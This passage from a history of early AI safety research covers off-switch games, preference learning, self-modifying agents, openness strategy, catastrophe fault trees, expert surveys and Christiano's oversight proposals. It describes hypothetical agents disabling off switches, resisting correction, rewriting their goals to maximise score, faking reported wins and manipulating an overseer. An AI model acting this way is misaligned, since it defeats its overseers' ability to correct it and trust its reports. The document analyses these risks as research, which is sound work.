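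Another limitation is that a robot able to learn about people in other ways may have a reason to disable its off switch first, then gather information and decide for itself whether to act. Even if it doesn't do this, it has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of what people want. So although uncertainty can make a machine accept correction in the game, the machine may not keep accepting it.

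### Preferences and mistakes

All of this research required some model of how people's choices relate to what they want. Most programs that inferred preferences treated human mistakes as occasional and random, but many mistakes follow a pattern. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, such a program will infer that they want to smoke.

Owain Evans of FHI had an FLI grant to work on this with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman of Stanford. Their 2015 paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, presents a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The bias they studied was giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone with this bias might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

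In their example, two people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she gives in and eats there. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A program that assumed both were rational could not easily explain either walk, because Alice could have gone to a nearer doughnut shop and Beth could have taken a shorter route to the café.

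The program considers many possible people, each with particular tastes, beliefs about which shops are open, strength of bias and amount of randomness. It calculates how probable the observed walk would be for each one, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the people who would have been likely to take it.

In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the detour to chance. The new program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is consistent with an even split and is weak evidence that people reason as the program does.

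Two other experiments support the program better. 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed, and who had seen earlier trips to the café, rated temptation the best explanation of both Alice's walk and Beth's. Smaller groups without this background wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were also the three the program rated highest. But the experiments compare the program with human opinion, and people can misjudge each other's motives, so the authors wanted to find a better standard.

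Alice's walk also shows why it is hard to separate bias from preference. She may have given in to temptation, liked the second doughnut shop better, or not known that the first was open. The program can list these explanations and estimate how probable each is, but its estimates depend partly on what its designers assumed about people beforehand. The donor who reviewed the year's papers thought this paper and a related one were among the best work on the subject, but objected that they offered no way to tell which combination of values and biases was correct.

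More observations don't always reveal what a person wants. If someone eats doughnuts every day, a strong liking for them and a weak will can each explain exactly the same behaviour. Whether a machine should bring this person doughnuts or hide them depends on which explanation is correct.

The problem can be solved in some settings. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studied people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. The preference to be learned was how they weigh one type of mistake against the other. The paper gave conditions under which an observer can identify this preference exactly, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. Surprisingly, this was easier when the decisions were more uncertain. But such a preference is far simpler than everything a person values, which Evans eventually hoped a machine could learn.

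### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra studied idealised agents, as MIRI did, but started from reinforcement learning. Its senior member, Marcus Hutter, had defined AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent with unlimited computing power. Jan Leike, who was at ANU before he moved to FHI and DeepMind, led a paper with MIRI researchers on agents that have to predict each other. Such an agent can learn a rival's strategy only if it initially gives that strategy some probability, which is hard to ensure when the rival is also trying to predict the agent. They defined a class of agents that all give some initial probability to one another's strategies.

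Tom Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues asked when an agent able to rewrite its own program would change its goal. Omohundro had argued that it would keep its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) found that this is true only of agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the goal or decision rule it will have at the next step. They compared three types of agent:

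- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to give itself a goal that awards full marks whatever happens.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present goal, but predicts its own behaviour as if its decision rule could never change. It sees no difference between modifying itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident.
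- A **realistic** agent scores the future by its present goal and correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would behave. It makes only changes that do no harm by the standard of its present goal.

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing moves and discovers that a fault in the program lets it type a command to change its own goal. A hedonistic agent changes its goal to "always return 1", the highest possible score. It then has no reason to play well, and may act only to stop anyone from changing the goal back. A realistic agent predicts that its future self would win fewer games after such a change. It leaves its goal alone because it still evaluates the change by games won.

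This proof confirmed what many people in the field already believed, but also showed designers which mistake to avoid. It assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and it covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

A realistic agent also protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one, so it resists correction. It may undo other safeguards too. Leike and Hutter had shown that ideal learning agents may explore too little and keep a false picture of the world. Designers can force an agent to experiment more, but experiments usually lower its expected score, so a realistic agent may remove that part of its program.

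The same reasoning applies to machines that learn what people value. If learning replaces the agent's goal with an improved one, a realistic agent has a reason to stop learning, because the improved goal is worse by the standard of its current goal. The robot in Russell's games avoids this problem because its goal is always to give the human what she wants, and learning changes only its beliefs about what that is. But it interprets her behaviour through a model that its designers wrote, and if the model represents her weaknesses as wishes, the robot has no reason of its own to replace it.

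## What were the strategy and policy researchers studying?

A technical method of controlling advanced AI would help only if the people who built the AI used it. AI strategy researchers studied who those people might be, what pressures they would work under, and what anyone could do beforehand to make a good outcome more likely. For example, a company might spend less time on safety if it led its rivals by weeks rather than years. Nobody could observe a race to build advanced AI in 2016, so the researchers relied on arguments, simple models, historical comparisons and surveys.

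### FHI in 2016

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) thought its advantage over other groups was in strategy. It grew by a third in 2016, to about 24 people, counting support staff and research associates, some of whom worked mainly elsewhere. Many of the 24 didn't work on AI; FHI also studied biotechnology, ethics and why astronomers have found no sign of alien life.

FHI's strategy work centred on the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which it ran jointly with Cambridge and FLI had funded. Bostrom directed the centre, which hired Miles Brundage as a policy researcher. Brundage began a computer simulation of how openness affects competition between AI developers, and helped organise a workshop for February 2017 on how "bad actors" might use AI. Toby Ord, another FHI researcher, drafted a comparison of the development of the atomic bomb and of AI. According to the Future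 of Humanity Institute (2016), participants at a workshop with MIRI in May discussed whether countries might develop AGI together, as they had built the International Space Station. FHI staff also gave evidence to parliaments in London and Brussels.

The Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford group that worked closely with FHI, studied policy on catastrophes in general. Its main report of the year covered events that might kill a tenth of the world's population. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked for both groups, argued with two colleagues that society may spend too little on preventing rare, enormous disasters compared with smaller, more frequent ones. In another paper, he and others proposed using liability insurance to decide when scientists should do experiments that might make viruses more dangerous. A laboratory that must buy insurance has to consider the harm it might do to other people.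 The same reasoning could apply to an AI company, but only for accidents where someone survives to make a claim and an insurer can pay it.

### Should AI developers publish everything?

OpenAI's founders had promised to share their work, and whether AI developers should do so became the most topical question in AI strategy. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (April 2016) that the answer for the next few years might differ from the answer for the period just before superintelligence.

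Openness looked good in the short term. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so releasing them would let more people benefit. The gain would be small, because Google, Facebook and others already published much of their research.

The effect of openness on future research was harder to predict. A company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to pay for it. But sharing avoids duplicated work, and talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom guessed that progress would speed up if one developer chose to be more open, but he couldn't say what would happen if a law or a change in professional norms pushed all developers to be more open. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm for some years, for instance through safer cars and better medicine.

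For the long term, he asked how openness would affect alignment, which he called the control problem, and the political problem of getting the people who control an advanced AI system to use it for the common good.

His main worry was that openness would make the race closer. Suppose the leading developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test its controls. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it can wait and still be ahead. If its rivals have the same code and are a month behind, a less careful team may overtake it while it waits. A narrow lead is also a problem if the safe version of the system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. And the more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

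A simple model in the paper shows why openness would bring more teams close to the lead. Building the AI requires several key ideas, and each researcher has the same chance per year of finding each one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five ideas and one researcher has a 40% chance of finding each idea within ten years. A lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding all five, while a team of ten has a 97% chance. If others have already published four of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises to 40%. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power, which openness doesn't equalise.

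Elon Musk had defended OpenAI by arguing that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that openness made such a monopoly less likely, but he thought a world with many independent powers had its own dangers. Some future technology might make attack much easier than defence, such as a microbe that is cheap to engineer and very expensive to protect against. The more people who could make it, the more likely someone would be to release it.

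He also doubted that AI systems would keep one another in check if there were many of them. They might share a flaw, and open code would make this more likely because developers would copy the same design. Competition between the systems would not necessarily protect people either, just as competition between modern humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside them.

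Bostrom therefore judged different kinds of openness separately:

| What developers share | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Good, if this doesn't reveal too much else |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because this helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
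| Science and source code | Good at first, but probably harmful close to superintelligence |

The last row suggests that a developer should be open at first and closed later, as Ilya Sutskever had privately proposed to Musk that January. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

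His conclusion also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a strong reason to want superintelligence sooner, since it could cure disease. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care more about avoiding extinction, even if that means superintelligence arrives later.

The argument about racing is persuasive if the leading developer is careful. A careless leader might use a long lead to make its system more powerful, in which case having a close rival would do less harm. Bostrom didn't estimate how likely either case was or how large the effects would be, and he called his analysis tentative. Safety researchers disagreed about openness, as Krakovna (2016) observed that August in *Clopen AI*. She thought many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create AGI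 and choose its values.

### The politics of AI

Bostrom's analysis left open how rival developers or states might agree to slow down. In December 2016, he and his colleagues Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn released a working paper, "Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence", which set out what they saw as the main considerations for coordinating and governing the development of advanced AI.

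Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale, and Flynn managed research projects at FHI. They founded the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which aimed to help researchers and political actors choose the best strategy for AI's development. By the end of the year it had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, far more people than FHI paid to work on strategy. This suggests that more people wanted to work on the subject than there was money to pay. FHI planned to recruit an international relations specialist in 2017 and to study what should happen if advanced AI arrived unexpectedly soon.

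### A fault tree for catastrophe

GCRI's Tony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees to study how AI might go wrong. Engineers use the same method for nuclear power stations, starting with an accident and working backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, considered one kind of scenario. People build an AI that can improve itself, it becomes superintelligent, it gains enough power to dominate the world, and it uses that power to cause a catastrophe. In their tree, this requires six conditions to hold together. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought most of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold:

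| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | 80% |
| People build an AI able to improve itself in this way | 50% |
| Containment fails | 50% |
| People's attempts to give it safe goals fail | 51% |
| It doesn't adopt safe goals of its own accord | 80% |
| Nobody can deter it | 100% |

Because all six conditions must hold, the probabilities multiply, and the result is about 8%. Halving any one of them halves the total.

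The fourth figure comes from further down the tree, which covers two kinds of safety measure. Designers can build some into the AI before they start it and apply others while it is improving itself. Suppose each kind has a 30% chance of failing and the failures are independent. If safety requires both kinds to work, the chance of failure is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%. If either kind is enough, safety fails only when both do, and the chance is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The risk of catastrophe is 8% in the first case and 1.4% in the second.

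Barrett and Baum didn't know which of these structures was right, so they labelled this part of the tree "AND/OR?". The invented example shows how much depends on the answer, though it assumes too much independence, since a careless team would probably do badly at both kinds of measure. Barrett and Baum also described containment inconsistently. They first wrote that it fails if either limits on self-improvement fail or people fail to contain the finished superintelligence, and then restated this as requiring both failures.

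The tree helps locate disagreements. Some critics doubted the first condition because they weren't convinced that people could build such a machine. Others thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would become altruistic, so the fifth condition would not be met. Bostrom argued that nobody could deter a superintelligence with so much power, which is why the example uses 100% for the sixth.

The tree also shows which condition each precaution affects. A review board could refuse to approve a dangerous project, as American health officials can with some biomedical research, and so make it less likely that anyone builds the AI. But the board might not know about secret projects or have authority over foreign ones. Research on safe goals would make the fourth condition less likely without affecting the second. Barrett and Baum left out catastrophes that don't involve a self-improving AI taking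 control, so even with good figures their model would not give the total risk from AI.

Baum also wrote about how to persuade AI researchers to care about safety, in "On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". He warned that some ways of presenting the issue could alienate the people whose cooperation mattered most. He argued, for instance, that talk of an "AI arms race" works against a culture of safety. This was awkward for strategy researchers, since competition between developers was one of their main subjects. He suggested that the armed forces and the car industry might help to build a safety culture.

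### Cambridge's slow start

In December 2016, four years after its founding, CSER still had no published research on its website. It told a donor who asked that several papers were in peer review and couldn't be shared yet. It had also had trouble hiring. In August it had published a list of research in progress, but outsiders had no way to judge the work.

Until then CSER had done more to bring people together than to produce research. It held a four-day workshop with FHI on policies for responsible AI development, and other meetings on biological engineering and on making materials atom by atom. Its greatest success was helping to win the £10 million grant for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. FHI received part of that grant. The donor wondered whether the new centre, also in Cambridge, would find it easier to hire people than CSER had.

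### Asking the experts

Strategy for advanced AI depends on how soon the technology might arrive. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace had co-founded, collected evidence on this question. In one article, it argued that the world's existing computers could run only a fairly small number of emulated human brains, so a sudden breakthrough in emulation would not immediately transform the world.

Its best-known work is a series of surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, which ran in May and June 2016. The survey went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

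On average, respondents put the chance of this at 10% within nine years and 50% within 45 years, or by 2061. The median respondent gave a 20% probability that its long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely good" and a 5% probability that it would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

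People with strong views may be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI, so the invitation didn't mention the subject. Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. This makes it less likely that the sample was badly skewed, but it can't rule out a difference in opinions.

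A bigger problem is that the answers were inconsistent. Respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every task expected it to take 45 years, but those who were asked about every occupation expected it to take 122. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents also expected the job of AI researcher to take between 80 and 124 years to automate, depending on where they had studied.

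Forecasts also differed depending on whether respondents were asked for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening or how likely it is to happen within 25 years. Nobody knew which question gave more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to both.

People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. The large regional gap suggests that the dates did not come mainly from knowledge of the technology.

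There were also general reasons to doubt expert forecasts. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that experts in politics had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study. They hoped AI would be easier to forecast because long-term progress in many technologies is fairly regular. Bostrom (2017), in a set of slides from that January titled *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, gave the example of Lee Sedol, who wrongly expected to beat AlphaGo by "a near landslide" after seeing how it played in an earlier match.

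Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had produced earlier dates. They questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. But they asked only about machines that could do most human professions, which is an easier standard to meet.

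### How the forecasts changed

Researchers' forecasts changed little for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a separate survey from late 2019, in which researchers put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2022 and got almost the same date. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave the new date as 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, which may explain much of the change.

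AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The date had moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Wording still affected the answers. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098, and the researchers could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

Respondents to the later surveys also estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the median estimate in 2023 was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

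The doubling of the median overstates the change. In 2024, only 51% of respondents across three versions of the question gave a probability of 10% or more, so a few lower answers could have put the median below 10%. The 5% from 2016 also isn't directly comparable, because that question was about "extremely bad" outcomes of high-level machine intelligence and didn't mention disempowerment.

The 2024 edition of the survey had a response rate of 10%, about half that of 2016, and drew its sample from researchers published at six venues instead of two. Portfolio reports that the survey team thought it probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies had been publishing less and less at those venues.

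## Who worked alone or in very small groups?

Much of the thinking about AI risk in these years appeared on blogs and forums instead of in journals. LessWrong was the oldest and most general forum, and MIRI ran a smaller one for technical work. Paul Christiano had a blog about what he called AI control, and Yudkowsky wrote for a website called Arbital. Someone who posted an idea could get detailed objections from the few people who had thought hardest about the same problem.

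People often called these writers independent researchers, though one person might have a university post, a grant from FLI and an associate's title at MIRI at once. Rice's database links Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, to four organisations over the years, including MIRI and GCRI. It links Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematical researcher, to two, including MIRI.

### Paul Christiano

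Christiano had more affiliations than anyone else. In 2016 he was a doctoral student at Berkeley with an FLI grant, an adviser to Open Philanthropy and a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He became an intern at OpenAI in mid-2016, but his slides from January 2017 still list Berkeley as his institution. Filan (2021), who interviewed him, says he finished his doctorate in 2017 and then went to OpenAI.

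Unlike MIRI, he wanted to start from whatever kind of AI turned out to work and build an aligned version of it. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) required this version to be nearly as efficient as the original and to stay aligned as the technology improved. If alignment made a system much slower or more expensive, developers would have a reason to skimp on it, and unaligned systems would gain influence.

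### An agent that seeks approval

Most people who worked on alignment assumed that an advanced AI would pursue a goal, and asked how to give it a good one. In December 2014 Christiano suggested building an agent that chooses actions in a different way. His essay, *Approval directed agents*, which is also on Arbital, describes a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur makes each decision in three steps:

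1. It considers the actions it could take now.
2. For each one, it estimates the rating Hugh would give if he thought about that action at length.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action, so Hugh doesn't have to rate them all and one person can oversee many agents. The imagined Hugh can also have hours to think, powerful computers and a team of assistants, even for a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second.

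The disadvantage is that Arthur takes an action only if it would look good to Hugh. Unlike an ordinary chess program, Arthur can't play a winning move that no person understands. Christiano thought Hugh could partly overcome this by rating smaller steps, such as which lines of play to examine, instead of the final move.

In return, Arthur should be safer when something goes wrong. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, Arthur has no reason to resist correction unless Hugh would approve of it resisting. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do mediocre work, and Hugh will probably notice.

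Hugh still has to choose his ratings with care. Suppose Arthur wants to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so it crosses. Hugh can prevent this by penalising needless caution only slightly. If he rates staying put 0.995 when the bridge was safe, Arthur expects a little over 0.995 for staying and doesn't cross.

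Christiano's own main doubt was that Arthur might have goals internally even though it was designed to work without them. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur might need to plan, for instance by running a calculation because it will improve the prediction. Christiano answered that Hugh's approval could govern these internal choices too, down to the level where a program simply follows its instructions. He didn't know whether anyone could build an intelligent system this way.

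Arthur may also search so well that it finds actions that only look good, or whose descriptions would manipulate Hugh into approving them. This danger grows as Arthur becomes more capable than Hugh. The proposal therefore needs an overseer at least as capable as the agent, and people can't fill that role for a superintelligence without help.

### An assistant that helps to train its successor

Christiano's second idea was that the help could come from the AI itself. He first described it later in December 2014, and developed it in 2016 with his FLI grant. *Capability Amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives the example of an assistant that can't say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with 20 seconds to answer asks it three easier questions. It replies that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water, that a litre dissolves 360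 grams of salt, and that a litre dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. From these answers, the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

With more time, a person could do much more. In Christiano's general version of the problem, the person has a day and the assistant takes one second to run, which allows up to 86,400 questions one after another. But nobody wants to wait a day for every answer, so he proposed to train a faster system on the results:

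1. A person trains a weak assistant, by showing it what to do or by rating its attempts.
2. The person works with copies of this assistant, taking as long as necessary, and makes better decisions than the assistant would alone.
3. These decisions serve as training for a new assistant, which learns to make them quickly by itself.
4. The person works with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats.

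At each stage, the person and the previous assistants together oversee the system in training, and they need to be only slightly more capable than it is. If every stage keeps the assistant aligned, the last assistant should be very capable and aligned.

Christiano described how the scheme might fail if the task were to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Suppose each worker is a copy of a person who has never studied calculus and has only one day, too little time for any copy to learn the theory. The understanding would have to be spread across a huge number of copies, who would still have to write correct sentences about it. He thought this sounded hard, and he admitted that his problem might turn out to be the original alignment problem restated.

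The later slides add other unsolved problems. The new assistant has to learn reliably, including in situations its training didn't cover, and it has to learn from few human judgements, because people can't check many decisions this carefully.

### MIRI's objection

Yudkowsky objected that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. MIRI published his argument in 2018, together with Christiano's replies. He used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The man and the rules together can hold a conversation in Chinese, though the man understands none of it. If this system orders a meal, the man's own taste in food doesn't affect the order.

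Yudkowsky thought Christiano's scheme might be like a group of workers who can each learn algebra in a day but never calculus, and who together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. However kind the workers are, none of them understands the method, so none can tell whether the system is using it to do good or harm.

Christiano replied that he didn't assume that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought a system becomes misaligned because some process inside it is searching hard for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. He agreed that a large enough group of well-meaning agents could carry out a dangerous search without realising it, and that the scheme would then fail.

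Yudkowsky was more hopeful about one version of the idea, in which an AI imitated a good person exactly. Such an AI would have that person's values and no hidden additional ones. But he thought imitating a person exactly was harder than outperforming one. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator and still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI able to imitate people perfectly would probably have to be superintelligent already, and nobody would yet know how to align it.

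Christiano accepted this and said he was relying on other methods. One was to give the overseer enough insight into the new assistant's reasoning to notice harmful side effects. Another was to find situations where the assistant was likely to fail badly. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

This exchange narrowed the disagreement to a testable question, which was whether people can divide difficult intellectual work into small pieces without losing control of what the whole is for. Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and trying them. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a later interview, still describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as messy and imprecise.

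### Other independent writers

**Wei Dai**, a programmer who had earlier proposed a forerunner of Bitcoin, was one of Christiano's most persistent critics. He was more pessimistic than both Christiano and MIRI on two points. He thought people would need a lot of help and a safe environment to work out what they really value, because philosophical opinions tend to diverge when nobody can check them by experiment or proof. In Christiano's scheme, people would instead have to judge messages from very capable and possibly hostile machines under time pressure. Dai also expected aligned AI to need more resources than unaligned AI, since it must serve complicated values and protect its overseers from attack. He concluded that the field should also look for other approaches. Christiano once replied to him on his blog that thinking more carefully had made him more pessimistic too.

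**Yudkowsky** wrote articles on Arbital that named problems researchers kept meeting. Arbital was a start-up that aimed to explain mathematics more intuitively, and he advised and partly owned it. MIRI paid him to write about AI risk there, so he was hardly independent. One of his terms was "edge instantiation", which means that the best way to satisfy a simple goal is usually an extreme case that nobody had in mind. An AI told to make people smile might cover the planet in tiny pictures of smiling faces. Another term, "patch resistance", means that forbidding one bad solution leaves the underlying fault in place. If the designers forbid pictures, the AI moves to the next most extreme option, perhaps paralysing people's faces.

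**Vanessa Kosoy** worked on a problem close to the one that led MIRI to logical induction. In the draft that divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers, she asked what it means to estimate a quantity well without enough time to compute it. She called an estimator optimal if no other efficient program has a noticeably smaller average squared error. Her definition used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, whereas MIRI's definition used an imaginary market.

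**Roman Yampolskiy** classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger summarise his scheme in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. He sorted dangers by whether they arise before or after deployment, and by whether they come from someone's intention, a mistake, the environment or the system itself, which makes eight categories. For example, a military weapon is dangerous on purpose and before deployment, while a cosmic ray that corrupts the memory of a working system is an environmental cause after deployment. The scheme is useful as a checklist, because research on stating goals correctly does nothing about a government that wants a dangerous system. It doesn't show which categories matter most.

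**Alexey Turchin** posted large diagrams, which he called maps, of possible catastrophes and possible ways to prevent them. His later paper with David Denkenberger arranges several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the disaster. It covers some risks that the paperclip argument leaves out, such as a computer virus with limited AI that writes convincing emails and spreads to many kinds of machine. But Turchin and Denkenberger didn't estimate how likely any scenario was, and a long list can make remote dangers look as serious as probable ones.

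**Gwern Branwen**, who published under a pseudonym on his own website, responded in a 2016 essay to Karnofsky's suggestion that powerful AI might come as a tool without goals. He argued that people would turn such tools into agents anyway, because a system that acts on its own saves its owner time, and one that chooses its own data and experiments can learn faster. These economic reasons don't show that agents have to come first.

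### Preventing the worst suffering

Turchin and Denkenberger left out "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. These were the main concern of the Foundational Research Institute, a small group whose writers included Brian Tomasik, Lukas Gloor and Caspar Oesterheld. Their priority was to prevent the futures with the most suffering, and intelligent life survives in many of those futures.

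This changed which failures they feared most. An AI that kills everyone and makes paperclips causes an existential catastrophe, but it may leave a world with relatively little suffering. An AI with almost the right goals might keep enormous numbers of conscious beings alive in misery. Suppose some research lowers the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, raising the chance of a good future by nine points and the chance of a future full of misery by one. Someone trying to prevent extinction would welcome the research, but someone concerned mainly with suffering might oppose it.

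Gloor therefore argued in 2016 for "fail-safe" measures, meant to make the outcome less terrible if attempts to align an AI system fail. He thought it might be much easier to avoid the worst outcomes than to get everything right. Oesterheld proposed one such measure, a backup goal that takes over if the system's main goal fails. Designers could choose a simple backup that at least avoids creating suffering.

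The institute's order of priorities depends on an ethical judgement that many people in the field rejected, because they thought losing a good future would be at least as bad as creating a terrible one. It also depends on how likely a near miss is, and nobody had good evidence about that. The case for fail-safe measures is less controversial, since almost every moral view counts vast suffering as bad.

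### Working without pay or review

Writing online let people work on questions that no university department or company would have paid them to study. Turchin and Denkenberger had no outside funding for their paper. Christiano could publish an unfinished idea, get objections from Dai, and change his mind in public. He later added a note to his essay on approval saying he no longer agreed with its section on systems found by blind search. A journal would have taken months to publish the first version, and few of its reviewers would have known the subject as well as his readers did.

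Publishing research in blog posts made it harder for readers to follow. Christiano's proposal was spread over many posts and kept changing, and Yudkowsky complained that he could never find one consistent set of details under which the whole scheme worked. A formal paper would have required Christiano to settle on one. Outsiders also had trouble giving credit for work published this way. The donor who compared the field's organisations in December 2016 concentrated on published articles, at the expense of blog posts.

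Informal critics also tended to share the writers' assumptions, and they checked arguments more often than facts. Turchin and Denkenberger call AI "millions of times more powerful than nuclear weapons" without giving a basis. They also cite the survey by Grace and colleagues for the claim that about 10% of researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023, but the 10% in that survey's main result was an average probability, not a share of researchers.

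Unpaid work was open mainly to people with savings, another job or a student's stipend. Christiano eventually offered some money himself in *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals. He expected to support subjects outside the usual research paradigms or researchers with unusual backgrounds, and he asked for work that would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general.

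## How did they recruit people and seek a hearing?

Blogs and forums mostly reached people who were already interested in AI risk. To reach others, the institutes ran workshops, summer programmes and sessions at academic conferences. They also answered government inquiries and joined professional committees, where they had to deal with AI researchers who thought the worry about superintelligence was misplaced.

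### Workshops and summer programmes

From 27 May to 17 June 2016, MIRI and FHI held a series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* states that the aim was to start conversations between people with different approaches to making AI reliable. More than 50 people from 25 institutions came, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). Only about 15 attended on an average day.

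Russell gave the opening talk, and his and Hadfield-Menell's work on cooperative learning and off switches prompted much of the discussion. Several participants, including Evans, Armstrong and Everitt, helped build safety tests for OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice tasks for learning programs. Participants told MIRI that the event needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused. Most of the people MIRI named in its account already worked on AI safety or had FLI grants, so the series probably did more to connect existing researchers than to find new ones.

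The summer fellows programme was closer to recruitment. MIRI ran it for 16 days in June with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the charity that had taken over the Singularity Institute's rationality teaching. The 14 participants ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors. They spent four days on CFAR's training, two learning MIRI's research agenda and three doing research together, then moved on to activities such as forecasting practice.

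MIRI had found one full-time and two part-time researchers through the 2015 programme, a useful result for an institute with seven research fellows at the end of 2016. But people willing to spend two weeks studying MIRI's agenda were already unusually interested in it, so some might have joined anyway.

MIRI also supported dozens of local MIRIx workshops for people elsewhere who wanted to work on its research problems. One workshop led to Everitt's paper on agents that can rewrite themselves. The donor who compared the field's organisations in December 2016 hesitated to give MIRI much credit for the paper, because his group in Australia was producing good work anyway. FHI took on interns, including David Abel, who wrote a paper with Evans on human oversight of reinforcement learning.

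The Future of Life Institute (FLI) went to machine-learning conferences to reach researchers who would never visit MIRI. It co-organised and sponsored workshops on reliable machine learning at ICML and on interpretable machine learning at NIPS, two of the field's main conferences, according to its *2016 Annual Report*. It also helped with a workshop on ethics and safety at the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. People could attend these workshops out of ordinary professional interest. FLI counted events and publications, but not how many people changed their research as a result.

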